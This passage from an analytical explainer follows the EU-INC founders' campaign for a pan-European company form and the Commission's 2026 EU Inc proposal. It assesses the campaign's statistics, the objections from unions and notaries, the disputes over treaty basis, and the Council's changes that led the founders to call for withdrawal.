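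The "no goodies" rule makes openness politically possible, because a government has less reason to keep large companies out of a legal form that saves them no tax. But the campaign did not follow the rule completely. The petition had asked for simpler cross-border employment, which the later design largely dropped, and the stock-option scheme is still a goodie. Its drafters say that it respects each country's right to set tax rates. However, it would determine when countries tax employees and what kind of income the gain counts as, and EU tax rules require unanimity.

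### Standardisation, mostly

Klinger wants the EU to write a new law and set up a public register. He says the campaign does "not advocate for the reduction of redtape", and he gives "let's remove GDPR" as an example of the extra demands that would make the project fail, because no government would give up so much at once.

Levels wants that repeal, and he wants a federal Europe with its own tax and legal system. That would go much further than EU-INC and would require national governments to agree unanimously to rewrite the EU treaties. Klinger would also welcome common tax and employment rules, and differs from Levels mainly in that he doesn't want to wait for them.

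Choosing an EU-INC would still free founders from some national rules, including minimum capital and visits to a notary, but it might also affect workers' representation. Employees of large German companies elect up to half of the supervisory board, while EU-INC's *Appendix II SE vs EU Inc* would require companies above a certain size only to consult employees on key matters. Board representation involves both company law and employment law, so a promise to leave employment law alone did not settle whether employees would keep their seats. By 2026, the campaign said in a new version of EU-INC's *FAQ* that German employees should keep the right to elect board members for German operations.

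### Testing the numbers

The campaign often cites the statistic that less than 18% of early-stage investments in Europe are "pan-European", meaning that the investor and the company are in different European countries. Klinger used it in his launch post on Product Hunt, and Orrick quoted it from him two weeks later. State of European Tech (2024), an annual report by Atomico, includes it only in a quotation from Klinger. The campaign's FAQ applies the same figure to "first-round" investments, a narrower category. None of these gives a source.

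The figure may still be about right. *Trends in cross-border venture capital investments in Germany and Europe* (Viete and Oschwald, 2025) used a commercial database to estimate where European startups got their funding between 2020 and 2024.

| Share of venture capital by value | Same country | Elsewhere in Europe | Outside Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds under €2 million | 68% | 17% | 15% |
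| All seed-stage investment | 56% | 22% | 22% |

For the smallest rounds, 17% is very close to Klinger's number. But the table measures money, while he seems to be counting deals, and a venture capital database probably misses many private angel investments. A good part of the other 82% comes from outside Europe, so it is not all domestic.

Klinger's explanation, "legal fragmentation", is harder to support than his number. Viete and Oschwald agree that differing rules raise costs, but they also say that investors find it hard to judge a very young company from far away. A common company form would not change that. Under "no goodies", national tax breaks would also remain, such as the Italian one that lets individuals deduct 65% of investments up to €100,000. Luigi Amati, who co-founded a network of Italian angels, told Tech.eu that incentives like these bias investors towards their own country.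 A fair test of Klinger's explanation would also need the share of American seed money that crosses state lines, which the campaign has not published.

Klinger's other number, the 1% daily disadvantage from his 2024 essay, is a thought experiment. In June 2025 he added that after a year it would leave a company with "90%+ lower momentum". The arithmetic is correct, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 365 times is about 0.03, a loss of 97%. But the assumption that the disadvantage compounds is weak. It describes a startup that does not grow at all while its rival grows by 1% every day and ends the year 38 times larger. A startup that got 1% less done each day would finish the year less than four days behind.

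Nobody has measured the 1%, and companies face legal friction when they incorporate, raise money or hire abroad, not every day. One investor told Tech.eu about a Spanish deal that the parties agreed before Christmas but did not close until May. A delay like that can put a company with little cash out of business, and it is better evidence for Klinger's case than the compound interest calculation.

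### Earlier European companies

The EU already has a European company form, the Societas Europaea (SE), available since 2004. Fewer than 3,500 exist, according to *EU Inc vs Societas Europaea (SE)*, an anonymous post on EU Inc News and not a strong source. *The EU Inc. Proposal* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, attributes the low uptake to complexity and high entry thresholds. An SE needs €120,000 in capital and must be formed from existing companies with a presence in more than one country, so individuals cannot start one from scratch.

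Almost no startup could use an SE, so the small number of SEs is weak evidence about demand for an EU-INC. It does suggest that companies won't adopt a form merely because it is European. The SE also supports Klinger's case against patching. It relies on national registers, and much of its company law comes from the country where it has its seat, so an investor still has to learn the local rules.

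The political precedent is more discouraging. In 2008 the Commission proposed a European private company form for smaller firms. The proposal needed unanimous approval, but governments could not agree, partly because they disagreed over workers' seats on company boards, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

### Access to Brussels

In December 2024 the campaign's leaders sent the petition to the Commission with more than 13,000 signatures, according to Orrick's *EU Inc. Envisions New Startup Structure* (2024), and called for a place in the Commission's 2025 work programme. They set a deadline of 15 January for submitting the full legal proposal. Not Optional lists the commissioners Michael McGrath and Ekaterina Zaharieva as its recipients. Later in January, the Commission promised a 28th regime for innovative companies in its Competitiveness Compass. Von der Leyen had made the same promise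 before the petition existed, so the campaign can't take credit for the idea. But it probably helped make the idea urgent, and it gave officials a detailed design to react to.

In June 2025, Klinger wrote that "Brussels is convinced" and that his team had met almost every politician working on the subject. He hoped for a text to vote on by the end of the year and the first EU-INC companies by late 2027 or early 2028. In Speedinvest's *Fixing Fragmentation* (2025), he advised other lobbyists to unite a whole industry behind one well-defined request. Levels, by contrast, had collected thousands of ideas.

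As the proposal approached, Zaharieva, another supporter, warned that a directive, unlike a regulation, could recreate the fragmentation it was meant to fix. In January 2026, *Financing Innovative Ventures in Europe*, a report for the French and German finance ministers, also recommended a 28th regime for company law.

The campaign had access to officials but did not control their decisions. In the June 2025 post, Klinger reports that officials kept returning to the patched national forms he opposed, because member states would accept them more easily. He adds, with a winking face, that when his team disagreed, they "frequently don't get invited again for feedback". The campaign's 2026 FAQ says that it advised the Commission for a year, and that the Commission "ultimately went with a different solution".

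## 2026: Brussels answers with EU Inc, and the founders turn against it

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Ursula von der Leyen announced that the Commission would soon propose a European company form called "EU Inc". Klinger's petition had used the name, with a hyphen, since October 2024. Lynch (2026), who speaks for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), an opponent of the plan, also traced the name to the "venture capital campaign group which lobbied for it" in *Brussels proposal risks race to the bottom on workers’ rights*.

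The European Commission's proposal, *The 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026), followed on 18 March. In its introduction, the Commission credits the Letta and Draghi reports and mentions the founders only as the "startup community", but officials had listened to them in two online workshops with startups and investors in 2025. A public consultation that year drew 1,467 replies, 80% of them from companies and private citizens, and most of those citizens were founders or investors.

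### The Commission's version

The Commission chose a regulation over a directive, as the founders had hoped, and opened EU Inc to every company. Governments, lawyers and business associations had agreed with Klinger that a workable definition of a startup was too hard to find. But an EU Inc would still be a national company. Each country would add the form to its own law, and founders would register in whichever country they liked. More than a hundred articles of common rules would cover matters such as shares, directors' duties and liquidation. The law of the country of registration would cover everything else, and each government would name the existing national company form whose rules would apply.

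| Subject | The founders' design | The Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | The same company law everywhere | A national form with common rules, and national law in the gaps |
| Registration | Online, in English, within 48 hours | Online within 48 hours for at most €100 with the Commission's template; five working days without it |
| Registry | One EU registry, with copies for national ones | One EU website that passes applications to national registers; a central register later |
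| Minimum capital | None | None |
| Investment contract | One standard contract, modelled on the SAFE | Companies may use instruments like the SAFE, but without a common contract |
| Stock options | Tax at sale, at the capital gains rate | Tax at sale, at whatever rate national law sets |

This would be a real improvement for the investor in Munich who wants to put €50,000 into a company in Vilnius. The rules on shares and directors would be the same as in a German EU Inc, and the articles of association would exist in Lithuanian and in "a language customary in the sphere of international business and finance", meaning English. The investor might still need advice on the underlying Lithuanian law. The Commission's design has far more common rules than the "asterisk" solutions that Klinger had rejected, but it is the same kind of solution.

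The stock-option rules came close to what the founders wanted. Anna, the campaign's fictional engineer, would owe no tax on her €20,000 gain until she sold her shares. The founders wanted every country to tax such gains as capital gains, but the Commission left that to national law. In a country that taxes capital gains at 25% and wages at 45%, having her gain taxed as wages would cost Anna an extra €4,000. She would also have to wait at least two years before using her options, and the scheme would exclude anyone who holds more than a quarter of the company, as many founders do.

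The Commission expects 308,000 companies to use the form over ten years and to save between €328 million and €440 million in administrative costs. That is about €1,100 to €1,400 per company, much less than the €10,000 legal bill that a Berlin investor had quoted to Tech.eu. The estimate leaves out investments that never happen because the law is unfamiliar, which Klinger considers the main loss. If he is right, the benefit could be many times larger, but neither he nor the Commission has estimated how much.

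### Workers and the choice of country

Trade unions object mostly to companies' freedom to choose where they register. Lynch imagines a company that operates in Belgium, with Belgian workers, but registers in Bulgaria and pays the Bulgarian minimum wage of €620 a month, while the average rent in Brussels is €1,476. Article 4 of the proposal applies the law of the country of registration to everything the regulation does not cover, which she argues includes workers' rights.

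Her wage example is probably wrong. Under Rome I, an existing EU regulation on contracts, an employer cannot use a contract to avoid the mandatory protections of the country where an employee usually works. Courts must apply Rome I whether or not the EU Inc law mentions it. The Commission also wrote that its proposal "does not affect Union or national employment law". But that assurance is in the recitals, the law's non-binding introduction, while Article 4 would be binding. Lynch has a fair point about the drafting, and the founders would lose nothing if legislators moved the assurance into the articles.

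The unions have a much better case on company boards. Suppose a team in Berlin registers an EU Inc in Estonia and grows to 2,500 employees, all in Germany. In a German company of that size, employees elect half of the supervisory board. Under Article 12 of the proposal, a company created from scratch follows the employee participation rules of the country where it is registered. Estonia has none for private companies, so the employees would get no seats.

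The Commission replies that it treats an EU Inc exactly like a national company, and that existing safeguards apply when a company moves across a border. Those safeguards require a company to negotiate with its employees once it has enough of them. A startup usually registers before it has any employees, so it would never have to negotiate. The Berlin team could already avoid negotiating by registering an ordinary Estonian company, because EU countries must recognise each other's companies. The EU Inc would make this existing gap cheap to use and familiar to investors.

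The founders give a more generous answer in their 2026 FAQ than the Commission does. They would let German employees keep their board seats for German operations. This would tie the seats to the place of work, which directly addresses the Berlin case.

Kirton-Darling and Barthès (2026), in *EU Inc Is a Deregulation Tool in Disguise*, raise two further objections on behalf of industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions. They think young companies fail because early funding runs out before sales arrive (the "valley of death"), not because registration is difficult. The Commission's small savings estimate gives them some support, although the proposal also covers investment and stock options. They also fear that multinationals will use the form to avoid national protections. That risk comes from opening it to all companies, which Klinger had insisted on for good reasons. BusinessEurope's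 *Proposed regulation on EU Inc. (28th regime)* (2026), a position paper from the main employers' lobby, welcomes the form, so interest in it extends beyond startups.

### Notaries and governments

In Germany and several other countries, a notary checks a new company's papers before it can register. Notaries told the Commission that these checks prevent fraud and that founders need legal advice. The eu-acc.com group had called the notaries a "cartel". The Commission kept the checks and let each country decide whether an official, a judge or a notary carries them out, but it capped how long the checks can take and how much they can cost. It also removed the notary from share sales, and it concedes that both changes would reduce notaries' income.

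The notaries therefore have money at stake, but the checks could still be useful. Under Article 14, the person checking would confirm that the articles of association are complete, that the name is acceptable and that the applicants have the legal capacity to act. This could stop someone from founding a company with a false identity. The unions have a stronger case than the notaries on letterbox companies, which have an address in one country and all their business in another. The checks would do little about these companies, because the Commission explicitly allows a company to have its head office and its registration in different countries.

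Some governments wanted to limit how much of their law the EU would replace. In a forum that Commissioner Michael McGrath set up in 2025, several participants, mainly from governments, were sceptical about going beyond company law into tax, employment or insolvency. A few governments wanted to keep a minimum capital requirement. The Commission answered that the new company form was optional and that national company laws were diverging further without it. Cost was probably not the main worry, since the Commission estimated that connecting all 27 countries to the new website would cost a one-off total of €2.7 million.

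Governments also had a legal argument. The EU can make a law only if an article of its treaties allows it, and each of the three articles that could be used here has a drawback.

| Treaty article | Kind of law | Votes needed in the Council | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Directive | Qualified majority | Each country writes its own version |
| 114 | Regulation | Qualified majority | Can harmonise national forms, but not create a separate European one |
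| 352 | Regulation | All 27 | One government can block it |

According to the Romanian site start-up.ro, the Societas Europaea is based on what is now Article 352 and took about 30 years to agree. The Commission based the EU Inc on Article 114 instead, which is why it is a national form. But Article 114 does not cover tax rules or employees' rights. The Commission argues that the law's provisions on both subjects are only a means to its main purpose.

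The Council's lawyers apparently disagreed with the choice. In a letter of 23 June, ETUC (2026) said they had warned of a "significant and high" risk that the EU's Court of Justice would annul the law. The opinion was not public, and ETUC had an interest in presenting it as damning. According to ETUC, the lawyers also said that all earlier EU company law rests on Article 50, which is not literally true, since the Societas Europaea does not. The risk is still serious for investors, because if the court annulled the regulation after thousands of companies had registered, those companies would need a new legal basis. In January, Parliament had recommended a directive under Article 50, which would be safer in court but could bring back the national differences that the founders wanted to remove.

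### The Council's position and the delay in Parliament

Ministers had scheduled a debate on the proposal for 28 May, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the 28th Regime Corporate Legal Framework* (2026). Observers then expected a final agreement by the end of the year. By September, supporters were worried about the direction of the talks, and Euronews' *50 CEOs and investors urge Brussels not to dilute the EU Inc* (2026) reported that 50 chief executives and investors had urged Brussels not to weaken the law. On 16 October, Tech.eu reported that the founders thought negotiators had gutted the law.

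The Council adopted its negotiating position a week later, on 23 October. It kept registration within two days for at most €100 but dropped the central register, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). The founders listed three other losses in IO+'s *European startups reject watered-down EU-Inc proposal* (2026):

- National authorities could challenge a company's choice of country.
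- Only companies with up to 750 employees or €150 million in revenue could use the stock-option scheme.
- The simplified insolvency procedure was gone.

Some of these losses matter more than others. The Council removed only a promise of a central register, which the Commission had planned to develop from its website later, but that promise was important to the founders. The insolvency procedure would have applied only to "innovative startups", a term whose definition the Commission had to borrow from a separate document.

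The limit on stock options would do more damage. Klinger had warned against this kind of size limit, and this one would affect a company just as it was hiring hundreds of people. A company that outgrew the limit would presumably have to offer later employees whatever scheme each country allows.

The most serious change is the challenge to a company's choice of country. Investors like Delaware companies because nobody questions why a firm with an office in Texas is registered in Delaware. If an authority could dispute an EU Inc's registration, the investor in Munich would want a lawyer to check it first, which is the expense the founders set out to remove. But the founders' complaint also points to a weakness in the original proposal. The country of registration would hardly matter if an EU Inc were really the same everywhere, but national law still fills the gaps, which is why unions and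 governments care about it too.

The change partly addresses the unions' main objection, but it did not end the dispute in Parliament. Euronews reported on 28 October that the proposal had stalled there because political parties and unions feared it would weaken workers' rights. The next day, Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026) described guarantees as the condition for progress. In its January resolution, Parliament had asked for both a new company form and strong protection for employees' board seats, so the disagreement is probably more about the guarantees than about whether to have an EU Inc. Euronews thought adoption in 2026 would be difficult.

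### The call to withdraw

On 19 November, at the Slush startup conference in Helsinki, EU-INC and another coalition, Startups for Europe, asked von der Leyen to withdraw the proposal and present it again. They had already sent her a joint letter supporting her original text and urging governments to reconsider. They argued that talks between the Commission, the Council and Parliament usually produce further compromises, so negotiators were unlikely to restore what the Council had removed. Lucien Burm, who chairs the Dutch Startup Association, called the result a "minimum viable policy", a play on the startup term for the simplest product worth releasing.

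With this call, the founders were defending the Commission's March text as a credible alternative to Delaware, although their own FAQ had described it as "a different solution" from theirs. They were also asking for withdrawal, as their opponent ETUC had done in June because it wanted a proposal that protected workers better.

IO+ reported that more than 26,000 signatories backed the call for withdrawal. But the petition had already passed that number in September, before the Council adopted its position, so the signatures show support for a European company form, not for withdrawing this one. Atomico's 2026 survey is better evidence that the idea remains popular. Half of the founders surveyed put an EU-wide company structure among their top three policy priorities, though Atomico is not a neutral pollster, since its founder was among the first to sign the petition.

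The founders would rather have no law for now than a bad one, as Tech.eu's *EU–INC calls on von der Leyen to withdraw and re-table EU Inc* (2026) explains. The history of the Societas Europaea supports their reasoning. Governments have not made it usable for startups in the 22 years it has existed, so a weak EU Inc could also stay weak for decades.

However, the same governments would vote on the new proposal, and the same unions and treaty articles would stand in the way. When the Commission withdrew its 2008 proposal for a European private company, no law replaced it. Threatening withdrawal makes sense, because von der Leyen has attached her name to the project and would not want to lose it. But actually withdrawing the proposal looks worse than continuing to negotiate, unless the founders can first change the minds of several governments.

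### A name without control

Von der Leyen adopted the founders' name, EU Inc, and Commission officials adopted the 48-hour deadline, the absence of minimum capital, the tax deferral and the principle that any company can use the form. They did not adopt a single registry from the outset, the common investment contract or a truly European legal form. This was still a remarkable result for a group of volunteers with no formal organisation, although Letta, Draghi and others had wanted something similar.

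The campaign then lost ground among national governments, where it had less influence. In October, they limited the stock-option scheme and removed the insolvency procedure. Several had already told McGrath's forum in 2025 that they did not want rules on tax or insolvency.

Klinger had adopted the "no goodies" rule to avoid such fights, but it could not keep worker representation out of the debate, because a company's choice of country also determines whether its employees get board seats. The founders' best offer was probably the one in their own FAQ, which would let companies choose their country freely but base employees' board seats on where they work. Unions could have defended that to their members, and founders would have given up little, since few startups ever grow large enough for German employees to get seats.

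The eu/acc label played no visible part in this dispute. The founders made their November call as EU-INC and Startups for Europe, and IO+'s report on it mentions neither eu/acc nor Levels. Levels's followers may still use the name online, but Klinger's side had stopped relying on it by mid-2025. Levels had put the word "deregulation" at the centre of his movement, but it now appears mostly in the unions' case against EU Inc.
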